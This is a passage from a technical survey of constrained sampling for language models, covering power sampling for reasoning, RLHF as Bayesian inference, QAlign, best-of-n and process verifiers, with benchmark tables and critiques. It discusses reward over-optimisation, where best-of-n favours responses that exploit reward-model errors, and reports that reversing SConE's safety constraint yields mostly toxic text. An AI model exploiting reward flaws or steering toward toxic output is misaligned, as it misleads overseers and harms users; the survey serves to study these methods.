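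The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ten steps. The first column of numbers comes from small benchmark tasks, such as writing logical expressions. The other two come from program fuzzing. For each method, a fuzzer started from 100 generated files and spent an hour creating variations of them, while the researchers measured what percentage of the tested program's branches ran at least once.

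| Method | Reduction in distance from the posterior, compared with masking | Branches covered in SQLite | Branches covered in an XML parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | – | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Uniform | 2.1 times | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Priority | 2.4 times | 33.7% | 12.8% |
| Restart | 5.1 times | 32.4% | 12.0% |

The reductions are rough estimates, because the researchers could only estimate the distance from samples, up to an unknown constant. Restart came closest to the posterior even though it keeps nothing from the current text. This is probably because masking often goes wrong early, as in the example with 0 and 1, and a uniformly chosen cut rarely falls that early. But a chain that always restarts has little advantage over drawing a batch of masked texts and picking one with suitable weights.

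All three chains covered more branches than masking alone. Of the three, Restart came closest to the posterior on the SQLite task too, but covered the fewest branches. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority is better at producing variants of the same file, which may be useful for fuzzing. Each method supplied 100 files, however long that took. A ten-step Restart chain generates eleven files for each one it supplies, so masking could have supplied about 1,100 files for the same effort. Nobody has tested whether those would have covered as many branches as Restart's 100.

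### Raising the model's probabilities to a power

Suffix resampling can also work without any outside requirement. *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model Is Smarter Than You Think* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses it to sample from the *power distribution*, which is proportional to p(x)^α with α greater than 1. This shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones. The constraint is φ(x) = p(x)^(α−1), so the model's own probability serves as the score.

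The idea comes from a debate about how models learn to reason. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some researchers think this training mostly sharpens the model's distribution, making its likely solutions even more likely. If so, sampling from a sharpened version of the original model's distribution might give the same improvement without reinforcement learning.

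Lowering the temperature is a familiar way to sharpen a model's distribution, but it raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales at every step, so the result differs from the power distribution. Suppose a model can write only three texts, "ab" with probability 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, the power distribution gives them weights of 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so "ab" has a probability of 61 per cent. At the corresponding temperature of 1/4, the first token is "a" with weight 0.4⁴ and "b" with weight 0.6⁴, so "ab" has a probability of only 16 per cent. Low temperature makes "b" even more likely as the first token because it is the more common opening, although both texts that begin with it are less likely than "ab". Karan and Du argue that this difference matters in reasoning, where a likely first step can leave only poor continuations.

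Like masking, low-temperature sampling chooses each token without accounting for later ones, and the chain corrects this in the same way. Let S be the sum of p(v)^α over every possible next token v at one step. If the chain uses low-temperature sampling to write new endings of the same length, the acceptance ratio reduces to the product of S along the new ending divided by the product along the old one. S is 1 when the model gives one token all the probability, and smaller when it spreads the probability over several. In the example, S is 1 after a and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 1/8 after b. A move from "ba" to "ab" therefore has a ratio of 8, and the reverse move 1/8. With these ratios, "ab" reaches its correct share of 61 per cent.

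Reasoning texts are long, so Karan and Du build them in stages. They use α = 4 and up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens each.

1. Add a block with low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, rewrite the text from there to the end of the current block, and accept or reject the result. Do this ten times.
3. Use the current text as the start of the next stage, and continue until the answer is complete.

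The target at each stage is the power distribution over texts of that stage's length. Earlier stages only provide good starting points, and later stages can still revise any part of the text.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved with a single answer. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, HumanEval contains programming tasks and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The researchers trained the comparison model in the last row with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

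| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched the model trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and surpassed it in programming. But on MATH500, low temperature alone provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained over ordinary sampling, with no extra computation. The paper's largest lead over reinforcement learning, 73.2 to 13.4 per cent on HumanEval with the small model Phi-3.5-mini, is also misleading because the training had lowered that model's score from 21.3 per cent.

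Karan and Du also found that power sampling keeps its answers varied. It solved more MATH500 problems than the trained model when each problem was given two or more attempts and counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

### What the extra steps cost

A rewrite replaces half of the current text on average. Adding this up over the stages, Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of steps per stage, T the length of the answer and B the block size. With N = 10, B = 192 and their average answer of 679 tokens, this gives 8.84. But the formula is accurate only for answers of many blocks. Adding up the four stages of a 679-token answer gives a factor of about 14. An answer that fills all 16 blocks takes about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

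The grammar chain takes less compute because it works on complete texts from the start. Ten steps with uniform cuts produce about as many tokens as six ordinary generations. Ten steps with a reward model produce the same number, but scoring each text takes extra time.

Several methods from 2026 try to make power sampling faster. Zhou and colleagues keep the staged chain but change where it cuts. They argue that a piece of reasoning contains a few decisions, such as whether to prove a theorem by induction or by contradiction, followed by many tokens that only work out the consequences. A cut at a uniformly random position usually falls among those tokens. Their sampler cuts most often where the model's *entropy*, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, has just risen sharply.

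To check that these positions are decisions, they cut off answers to MATH500 problems at different places and wrote 16 new endings from each. Of the 16 endings, 63 per cent gave distinct final answers where entropy had risen most, compared with 47 per cent where it had risen least.

They also prove that the entropy rule helps in a simplified model of reasoning, in which every text contains k decisions and all other tokens are forced. If the first decision comes at position b in a text of T tokens, a uniform cut reopens it with probability b/T, and an entropy cut with probability 1/k. With 1,000 tokens, four decisions and the first at position 5, these probabilities are 1/200 and 1/4. The mixing time is at least proportional to T/b for uniform cuts, but at most proportional to k for entropy cuts.

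The theorem assumes that the proposals are close to the target, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. Under that assumption, a chain that always started over would mix even faster, because it would resample the first decision at every step. The theorem therefore shows that entropy cuts are better than uniform cuts in this setting, but not that cutting in the middle is worth doing.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy cuts raised accuracy on MATH500 from 73.1 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 68.3 for low temperature. On the 2026 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, accuracy was 13.1 per cent with entropy cuts, 9.5 with uniform cuts and 6.4 with low temperature, but these differences were not statistically significant. Across two models and three benchmarks, entropy cuts were significantly better than uniform cuts in two of the six cases.

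*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the Markov chain with a method that writes several trial continuations of each candidate block before choosing one. The trials estimate what could follow each block, which low-temperature sampling doesn't take into account. The paper reports that the method takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary generation and is up to ten times faster than the original chain. Zhou and colleagues' own version was the slowest sampler they tested and took nearly twice as long as the chains, so the speed seems to depend heavily on the implementation. In the same comparison, ordinary and low-temperature sampling were about ten times faster than any power sampler.

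### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these methods work for a simpler reason. They think the samplers search for texts that are likely under the model and don't reach the power distribution. When they ran the Markov chain for 400 steps with a high α, it accepted almost only proposals that were more probable than the current text, and then it hardly moved. A sequential Monte Carlo version, Power-SMC, had a similar problem. It started with 64 partial texts, but after repeated resampling the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. Its output was also nearly the same for every α they tried, although the target distribution changes a great deal with α.

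If searching explains the gains, a simpler search should achieve most of them. Talwar and colleagues wrote 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reached 70.0 per cent on MATH500, compared with 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for low temperature alone. Their accuracy tests did not include the Markov chain. Zhou and colleagues compared their chain with a simple search. The search drew complete answers until it had used as many tokens as the chain, then kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The chain scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a simple search probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

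Even reaching the power distribution might not help. Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it directly, which avoids the question of whether a sampler has converged. For the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method, with 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. The version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training collapsed into giving answers that were far too short.

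The collapse follows from the target distribution. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so longer texts tend to be less probable, and raising the probabilities to a power magnifies the difference. Suppose a model gives each token of a hasty 10-token answer a probability of 0.8 and each token of a careful 100-token answer 0.95. The hasty answer is about 18 times as probable under the model, and about 100,000 times as probable under the power distribution with α = 4. Their training method also tends to concentrate on a few likely texts, which may have made the collapse worse. Karan and Du's samples, by contrast, were slightly longer on average than ordinary ones, possibly because ten steps per block had not brought the chain close to its target.

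Sharpening can also be harmful when a user combines several answers, for example by majority vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling can give correct lines of reasoning more total probability and still make the combined answer worse. Voting benefits from many different lines of reasoning, but power sampling concentrates on a few dominant ones.

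*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results so far. It tests Karan and Du's chain on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with no further training, and allowing up to 8,192 tokens per answer. The table compares the chain with ordinary sampling and with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token and takes no more compute than ordinary sampling.

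| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

On the 2025 problems, power sampling beat ordinary sampling but roughly tied with greedy decoding. It scored 13.75 per cent, or 33 correct answers in 240 attempts, and greedy decoding's rate would give 32. On the earlier problems, it did no better than ordinary sampling. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored below both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding on AIME 2024 and 2025.

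The chain also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Language models give repetitive text a high probability, as Kumar and colleagues saw with MuCoLa, so a sampler that favours probable text can produce repetitive text.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that power sampling helps on MATH500, but by only 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points across three models. This gain is smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points partly because Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution. With eight attempts per problem, the 4B model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 without it. Power sampling therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but didn't enable it to solve a wider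 range of problems.

Zhang and colleagues then let the same 4B model write most of each answer, but wherever its most likely token differed from that of a version trained by reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's token. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the accuracy that training had added on AIME. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models differed most, but running the chain only at such positions brought no gain, because sharpening the base model's own probabilities did not supply the right tokens.

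## Can sampling with a reward model replace fine-tuning?

A reward model adds information about human preferences to the language model's own probabilities, which are all that power sampling uses. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and train a network to predict the choice by giving each response x a score r(x). They then usually fine-tune the language model to write responses with high scores, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A Markov chain can sample from the distribution that this training aims for, without changing the model's weights.

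### The target of alignment training

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let p be the original model's distribution and q the fine-tuned model's. The training objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average score of texts drawn from q. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log q(x)/p(x) over the same texts. The number β sets the penalty for divergence.

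To find the best q, write r(x) as β log exp(r(x)/β) and combine the two averages:

J(q) = −β · E_q[log q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and let π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The denominator is then Z π(x), so

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π)

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π, so π is the unique optimum. This optimum is also a posterior of the usual form, with the constraint φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β).

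Suppose the reward for each of the four replies to the Sunday invitation is the logarithm of its politeness score, and β is 1. Then exp(r(x)/β) is the politeness score, and the optimum is the posterior computed at the start.

| Distribution | Average reward | Divergence from the model | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −1.37 | 0 | −1.37 |
| Always "Sorry, but thank you." | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
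| Posterior | −0.36 | 0.38 | −0.73 |

The last value is log 0.48, the logarithm of Z, and no other distribution can exceed it.

### Training as approximate inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as a description of what RLHF does. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and training adjusts the model's weights to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this kind of approximation *variational inference*.

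The reading also explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the objective is the average reward, which is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring text, as in the second row of the table. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. It would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the average. Researchers have seen training for reward alone make text less fluent and less varied in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

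Collapse also hurts a user who wants only one good translation, because choosing an answer by comparing many samples often works better than taking the most probable text.

If alignment is inference, it can fail because the reward model misjudges some texts, which makes the target distribution wrong, or because the method approximates the target poorly. Fine-tuning and sampling differ only in how they approximate the target. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, and the same weights then have to serve every prompt. Sampling takes more compute for every prompt, but running the sampler longer can improve the approximation for that prompt.

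The Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing β. Korbak and colleagues also say that it does not yet explain why the average reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The same pattern arises when the scores for a prompt are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimum raises the average score by σ²/β and has a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence.

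### Controlling a whole distribution

Some requirements apply to a model's outputs as a whole, such as that half of its biographies be about women. A reward model that scores each biography separately can't measure that proportion. Generative Distributional Control, a method by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021), handles such requirements with *moment constraints*, which fix the average of some feature over the whole distribution. Korbak and colleagues compare this method with RLHF.

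Let f(x) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and let m be the wanted share. Of all the distributions in which f averages m, the method targets the one closest to the original model:

π(x) = p(x) exp(λ f(x)) / Z

with λ chosen so that the average comes out right. To check that this is the closest, take any q in which f averages m. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ π) + λm − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every such q, so the divergence from p is smallest when q equals π.

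Suppose 10 per cent of a model's biographies are about women and the target is 50 per cent. Then exp(λ) must be 9, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9, the share of biographies that are not about women. Each biography of a woman becomes nine times as probable relative to the rest, and the proportions within each group stay the same. With several features, such as gender and profession, each has its own λ, and the values have to be found together.

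Once λ is known, exp(λ f(x)) is an ordinary soft constraint, so any of the samplers above could use it. But a chain produces the right share of each group only if it moves between the groups often enough.

Khalifa and colleagues instead fine-tune a model towards π by minimising KL(π ‖ q), whereas RLHF minimises KL(q ‖ π). Their method is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but the results are comparable. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works because it approaches a target distribution, and that maximising reward is not essential.

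### Sampling the target for each prompt

Faria and Smith (2025) introduced QAlign in *Sample, Don't Search*. QAlign samples the RLHF target with suffix resampling. It does not need the model's weights or token probabilities, so it could run on a commercial model whose service lets users supply the beginning of a response, though Faria and Smith tested only open models. Different users could also have different reward models.

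QAlign uses all the responses in the chain to choose its final answer, rather than returning one at random. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote. For open-ended tasks, it picks the response that shares the most words, on average, with the others.

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained specifically on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the chain ran longer, up to 4,096 responses per problem. Majority voting over independent responses soon stopped improving. *Best-of-n*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, outperformed QAlign for a while, then got worse. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched majority voting.

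The second experiment used Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers also released a general reward model and a version trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The table gives accuracy with 1,024 responses per prompt. MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge, TruthfulQA uses questions that often elicit common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether a response follows detailed instructions.

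| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

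QAlign has the best average, but the DPO model with voting is slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks. Most of QAlign's lead comes from TruthfulQA. When Faria and Smith compared the methods at equal computation, the DPO model was better with small compute budgets, but it stopped improving earlier and finished slightly behind. Sampling can therefore match preference training for an 8-billion-parameter model on these benchmarks, if the sampler runs a long chain for each prompt.

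Voting explains much of QAlign's advantage over best-of-n, since a majority vote that ignores the reward model also beats best-of-n by almost nine points on average. The weighted vote is a more informative comparison because it draws independent responses and weights each by exp(r/β), so with the same β and enough responses it must give the same answers as QAlign. After 1,024 responses the two averages were still eight points apart, so at least one method was far from the result it would give with unlimited responses. Weighting is inefficient when high-reward responses are rare. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of twice β, 1,024 weighted responses give only about as precise an estimate as 19 equally weighted ones.

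A chain of n steps generates about half as many tokens as n independent responses. But the steps have to run one after another, so the user waits longer than for independent responses, which can be generated in parallel.

Whether sampling or fine-tuning takes less computation depends on how many prompts the model will answer. The DPO training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so a 1,024-step chain on responses of 300 tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, without counting the reward model. By this rough estimate, the training takes as much computation as answering 7,000 prompts with QAlign. Sampling makes sense for a few difficult questions or a preference that changes often, but a service that answers millions of prompts would save computation by fine-tuning.

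### Why best-of-n gets worse

Best-of-n also has a target distribution, but the target moves as n grows. Let F(x) be the probability that another response from the model scores no higher than x. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns x with probability roughly

n · p(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹

because there are n chances to draw x, and the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. This is the RLHF optimum for the reward log F(x) with β = 1/(n − 1). Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call F the *calibrated reward* and describe the same connection. Every extra response therefore lowers β. For the original reward, Faria and Smith derive an approximate equivalent, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution or a mixture of two. With a single normal distribution and σ = 1, the equivalent β is about 0.62 for 16 responses and 0.32 for 1,024. The approximation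 gets the most likely score right but not the spread.

This would be harmless with a perfect reward model. But suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong and gets the highest score because of an error in the reward model. Such a response is returned about 1 per cent of the time with best-of-10, 63 per cent with best-of-1,000 and 98 per cent with best-of-4,096. The extra computation only makes this wrong response more likely, a problem researchers call *over-optimisation*.

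A converged chain doesn't have this problem, because β stays the same however long the chain runs. If the flawed responses score 2 points above all the others and β is 1, they get a weight of 0.001 × e², or about 0.7 per cent of the posterior, which is too little to win a majority vote. Running the chain longer brings their share closer to that figure.

Best-of-n can also avoid over-optimisation if n is kept small, since it never makes a response more than n times as probable as under the model. With a well-chosen n, it can come close to the RLHF optimum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this for long texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local scores. If the optimum may diverge from the model by δ per token and a text has m tokens, they set n = exp(mδ). The per-token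 divergence between best-of-n and the optimum then goes to zero as m grows.

The drawback is that n grows quickly with the length of the text. With δ = 0.1, n is about 22,000 for 100 tokens and 485 million for 200. The theorem also allows the total divergence to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length of the text. It does not cover reward models that judge a response as a whole, as they usually do. Faria and Smith prove that QAlign converges but give no bound on the number of steps, so the theory does not show that a Markov chain would need less computation.

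Developers can also train a model specifically for use with best-of-n. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best model for this purpose is again an RLHF optimum, but for a transformed reward. Their method improved the rate at which the trained model's chosen response beat the original model's, when both used best-of-n, by 3 to 8 per cent compared with other training methods.

### How much depends on β

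Fixing β prevents extra computation from making the answers worse, but it does not show which β is right. In the example with flawed responses, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises their share of the posterior from 0.7 per cent to 75 per cent, so even a chain that samples this posterior perfectly will return mostly flawed responses.

Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems from GSM8K. This gave β = 1 for the mathematics reward model and 0.5 for the general one, and they used these values on all five benchmarks. The acceptance rate depends on how much the scores vary relative to β, not on whether high-scoring responses are good, so this rule would choose the same β for an accurate reward model and a useless one with the same spread of scores. A safer procedure would compare several values of β on problems with known answers, or with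 new human ratings, and stop lowering β when quality stops improving.

The original model also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. If it writes a certain kind of flawed response only once in a billion tries, the reward model has to score those responses more than 20β above ordinary ones before they make up half of the posterior. A small error in the reward model matters more when the original model often writes texts that exploit it. The result therefore depends on the prior and the size of the reward model's errors as well as on β.

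### Scores for unfinished answers

QAlign's reward model scores only complete responses, so the chain may generate hundreds of tokens after an early mistake before it can reject them. A *process verifier* scores partial responses instead. The ideal verifier would compute c(s), the average of φ(x) over all the ways the model might complete the text s. Left-to-right sampling with c is exact. In practice, developers train a network V to estimate c from completed examples, and the errors in V's estimates can add up.

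*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that writes a, b or c with equal probability at every position, and a constraint that forbids c. All valid strings should be equally likely. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10 per cent. The sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. For 100 letters, the total variation distance from the posterior is about 0.19. For 10,000 letters it is about 0.98, because the small excess of a's at each step adds up to much more than the normal random variation in their number.

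A verifier's score may also reflect each token only after the next one has been generated. The score then can't help choose a token, so a left-to-right sampler reproduces the unmodified model. But a sampler that can delete tokens can use the delayed score to identify a bad token and remove it.

Their algorithm, VGB, does this with a random walk on partial texts. It starts from an empty text, and each step runs as follows.

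1. With probability 1/2, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, either delete the last token or add a new one. Deleting has weight V(s), where s is the current text. Adding the token y has weight p(y | s) V(sy).

The walk satisfies detailed balance, so in the long run it moves from s to sy as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to p(sy)V(sy). From a complete text x, the walk can only remove the last token, so it visits x in proportion to p(x)V(x). If V is exact for complete texts, the distribution over the complete texts it visits is the posterior, regardless of V's errors on partial texts.

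In the earlier example, the model starts with 0 in 90 per cent of cases. It reaches a valid ending with probability 0.1 after a 0, and always after a 1. If V is 1 for both first tokens, as masking assumes, the weights from 0 are 1 for going back and 0.1 for finishing, so the walk usually goes back. From 1, the two weights are equal. Complete texts starting with 0 and those starting with 1 end up in the ratio 0.09 to 0.10, so 47 per cent start with 0, which is the correct share.

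The speed guarantee does depend on the errors. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that V is exact for complete texts and within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth for every partial text. For texts of H tokens, the required number of steps then grows as H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ), apart from smaller logarithmic factors. After that many steps, the walk is at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and the distribution of such texts is within δ of the posterior. If the text is incomplete, the user runs the walk again, so the total work grows as H³. A modified walk reduces this to H².

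Few samplers for language models have a mixing-time guarantee like this. The guarantee requires V to be accurate on every partial text, which is a strong assumption because a network trained on examples may be accurate on most partial texts and badly wrong on a few. Masking, which sets V to 1 for every allowed text, can be wrong by an enormous factor. In the three-letter example, the true chance at the start of completing a 100-letter string without a c is about 10⁻¹⁸. Under a weaker assumption that limits only the average error on texts from the posterior, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB is unlikely to severely undersample good responses. They do not prove that it samples responses with the right frequencies, and the number of steps grows as H⁵.

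The experiments used small models, and to save time the program stopped at the first complete text instead of running for a fixed number of steps. In the example with 0 and 1, this shortcut would make 62 per cent of texts start with 0, which is better than masking's 90 per cent but still wrong.

Even so, backtracking helped. With a trained verifier on the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the posterior than the left-to-right sampler did, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in their distribution of lengths fell from 92 to 70, while the mix of data types and the number of distinct tests hardly changed. When the task was to avoid the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those produced by masking. These gains mostly required more computation.

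### Vision-language models

A target distribution for alignment can omit a learned reward model. In *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) apply suffix resampling to models that answer questions about images. They start from the power distribution, which can favour a fluent description that the image does not support. To counter this, they compare each token's probability with and without the image and penalise tokens that the image makes less likely. Two more factors penalise uncertainty about the next token and discourage answers that are repetitive or too short.

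With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 52.0 to 54.6 per cent. Power sampling alone reached 53.4, so the added factors contributed a little less than half of the gain. Penalising uncertainty without the image comparison lowered accuracy to 51.3, probably because it favoured confident mistakes. Four versions of the same model that were trained by reinforcement learning and had results on all five benchmarks scored between 53.0 and 56.1, and sampling beat all but the best.

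The sampler used 22 to 24 times as many tokens as greedy decoding, counting each token twice because the model has to run with and without the image. Jiang and colleagues reduced this to 15 to 18 times by rewriting only the two most recent reasoning steps and following an outline from similar solved questions. This version had an average accuracy of 54.3 per cent. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B also improved, from 65.3 to 73.2 per cent on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. But the paper lists a published score of 70.9 per cent for the unmodified model, so much of that gain may come from a low baseline.

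## Do these methods make generated text safer?

These methods treat safety like any other constraint. If φ(x) is the probability that a text x is harmless, the posterior is the model's distribution shifted away from harmful texts. In practice, φ is a trained classifier, so it is easier to show experimentally that a sampler satisfies the classifier than that its text is safer.

### The usual toxicity test

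Most studies of detoxification use RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of sentence beginnings from the web, some toxic and some harmless. The language model continues each of these prompts several times, and a classifier, often Google's comment-moderation service Perspective, scores every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Papers usually report the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Both figures rise with the number of continuations, so they are comparable only within one experiment.

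A sampler could do well on both by repeating a few harmless phrases. Papers therefore also report perplexity under another language model and count how many different words and phrases the continuations contain. Perplexity should stay close to that of unconstrained text, since a much lower value often indicates repetition.

Kumar and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on MuCoLa, their gradient-based sampler. They used GPT2-Large to generate 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. MuCoLa's constraint was that its own classifier assign a toxicity probability below 0.01. They then scored the results with Perspective and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic. DAPT fine-tunes the model on non-toxic text.

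| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, no constraint | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 37.1% | 13.0 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.9 |

MuCoLa cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by more than 80 per cent and lost little diversity. This is fairly good evidence, because the evaluation did not rely on the classifier that steered the text. But DExperts, which writes from left to right without a Markov chain, did nearly as well. Human raters found the two equally non-toxic and fluent, though they thought MuCoLa's text kept closer to the topic. The Markov chain therefore gave a modest improvement over DExperts but made generation much slower.

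The remaining risk is also larger than it may look. If all prompts were equally risky, 8.8 per cent of prompts would correspond to about one toxic continuation in 270, compared with one in 35 for GPT2-Large. The true rates are higher because real prompts differ in risk. GPT2-Large dates from 2019 and was not trained to refuse requests.

### Estimating safety from one rough draft

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* introduces SConE, which generates text from left to right and estimates c, the average of φ over the possible endings. Estimating c is especially hard with a neural classifier, whose score for a text can't be computed piece by piece. SConE simplifies both the language model and the classifier. It runs these steps for each of the most likely next tokens.

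1. Write a rough draft s of the rest of the text. To save time, a masked language model, ModernBERT, does this by Gibbs sampling, redrawing many positions at once.
2. Consider all the texts near s. Give each token the probability that the masked model assigns to it when the other positions contain the tokens of s. The positions are then independent, so the average embedding of all these texts is easy to compute.
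3. Run the classifier once on s to get its score and its gradient.
4. Estimate the average score of the nearby texts.

With e(s) for the average embedding of the tokens in s and ē for its average over the nearby texts, the estimate is

c ≈ φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s))

Suppose the classifier gives the draft a 0.70 probability of being harmless, and the gradient predicts that moving to the average nearby text would lower this by 0.10. The estimate for that candidate token is then 0.60. SConE uses these estimates to reweight the model's next-token probabilities, then draws a token.

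The approximation is good only if the possible endings resemble the draft and the classifier's score changes smoothly between them. One insult can change the score abruptly, and a single draft may not contain it. The published algorithm also passes the estimates through a softmax, so it multiplies each token's probability by a factor proportional to exp(c) rather than c. Like FUDGE, it has no later step to correct these errors.

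The test used Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, with 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts and ten continuations of up to 25 tokens each. Best-of-n chose the continuation with the lowest toxicity score from the classifier.

| Method | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 64.5% | 10.0% | 12.2 |
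| Best-of-n | 4.5% | 1.0% | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.0% | 0.5% | 14.9 |

SConE produced a toxic continuation for one prompt out of 400, compared with 11 for best-of-n and 149 for ordinary sampling. However, the same classifier steered the text and scored it. Mix and Match scored much lower on sentiment with an outside classifier, and a similar drop here could easily erase the difference between SConE and best-of-n. The large gap between both methods and ordinary sampling is more likely to remain, but confirming that would require an outside classifier.

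Reversing the constraint makes the method harmful. When the goal was toxic text, SConE produced at least one toxic continuation for 88 per cent of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 37 per cent for best-of-n, although perplexity rose to 23.9. SConE can steer towards text that the model rarely generates, whereas best-of-n can only choose among the texts the model produces.

### Correcting a text as it forms

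A text diffusion model fills in many positions gradually, so a program can correct the whole text before it is finished. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025) make this correction after every step. The model has a probability for each token at each position, and the program searches for the closest set of probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose most likely text meets the constraint. The model then continues from there.

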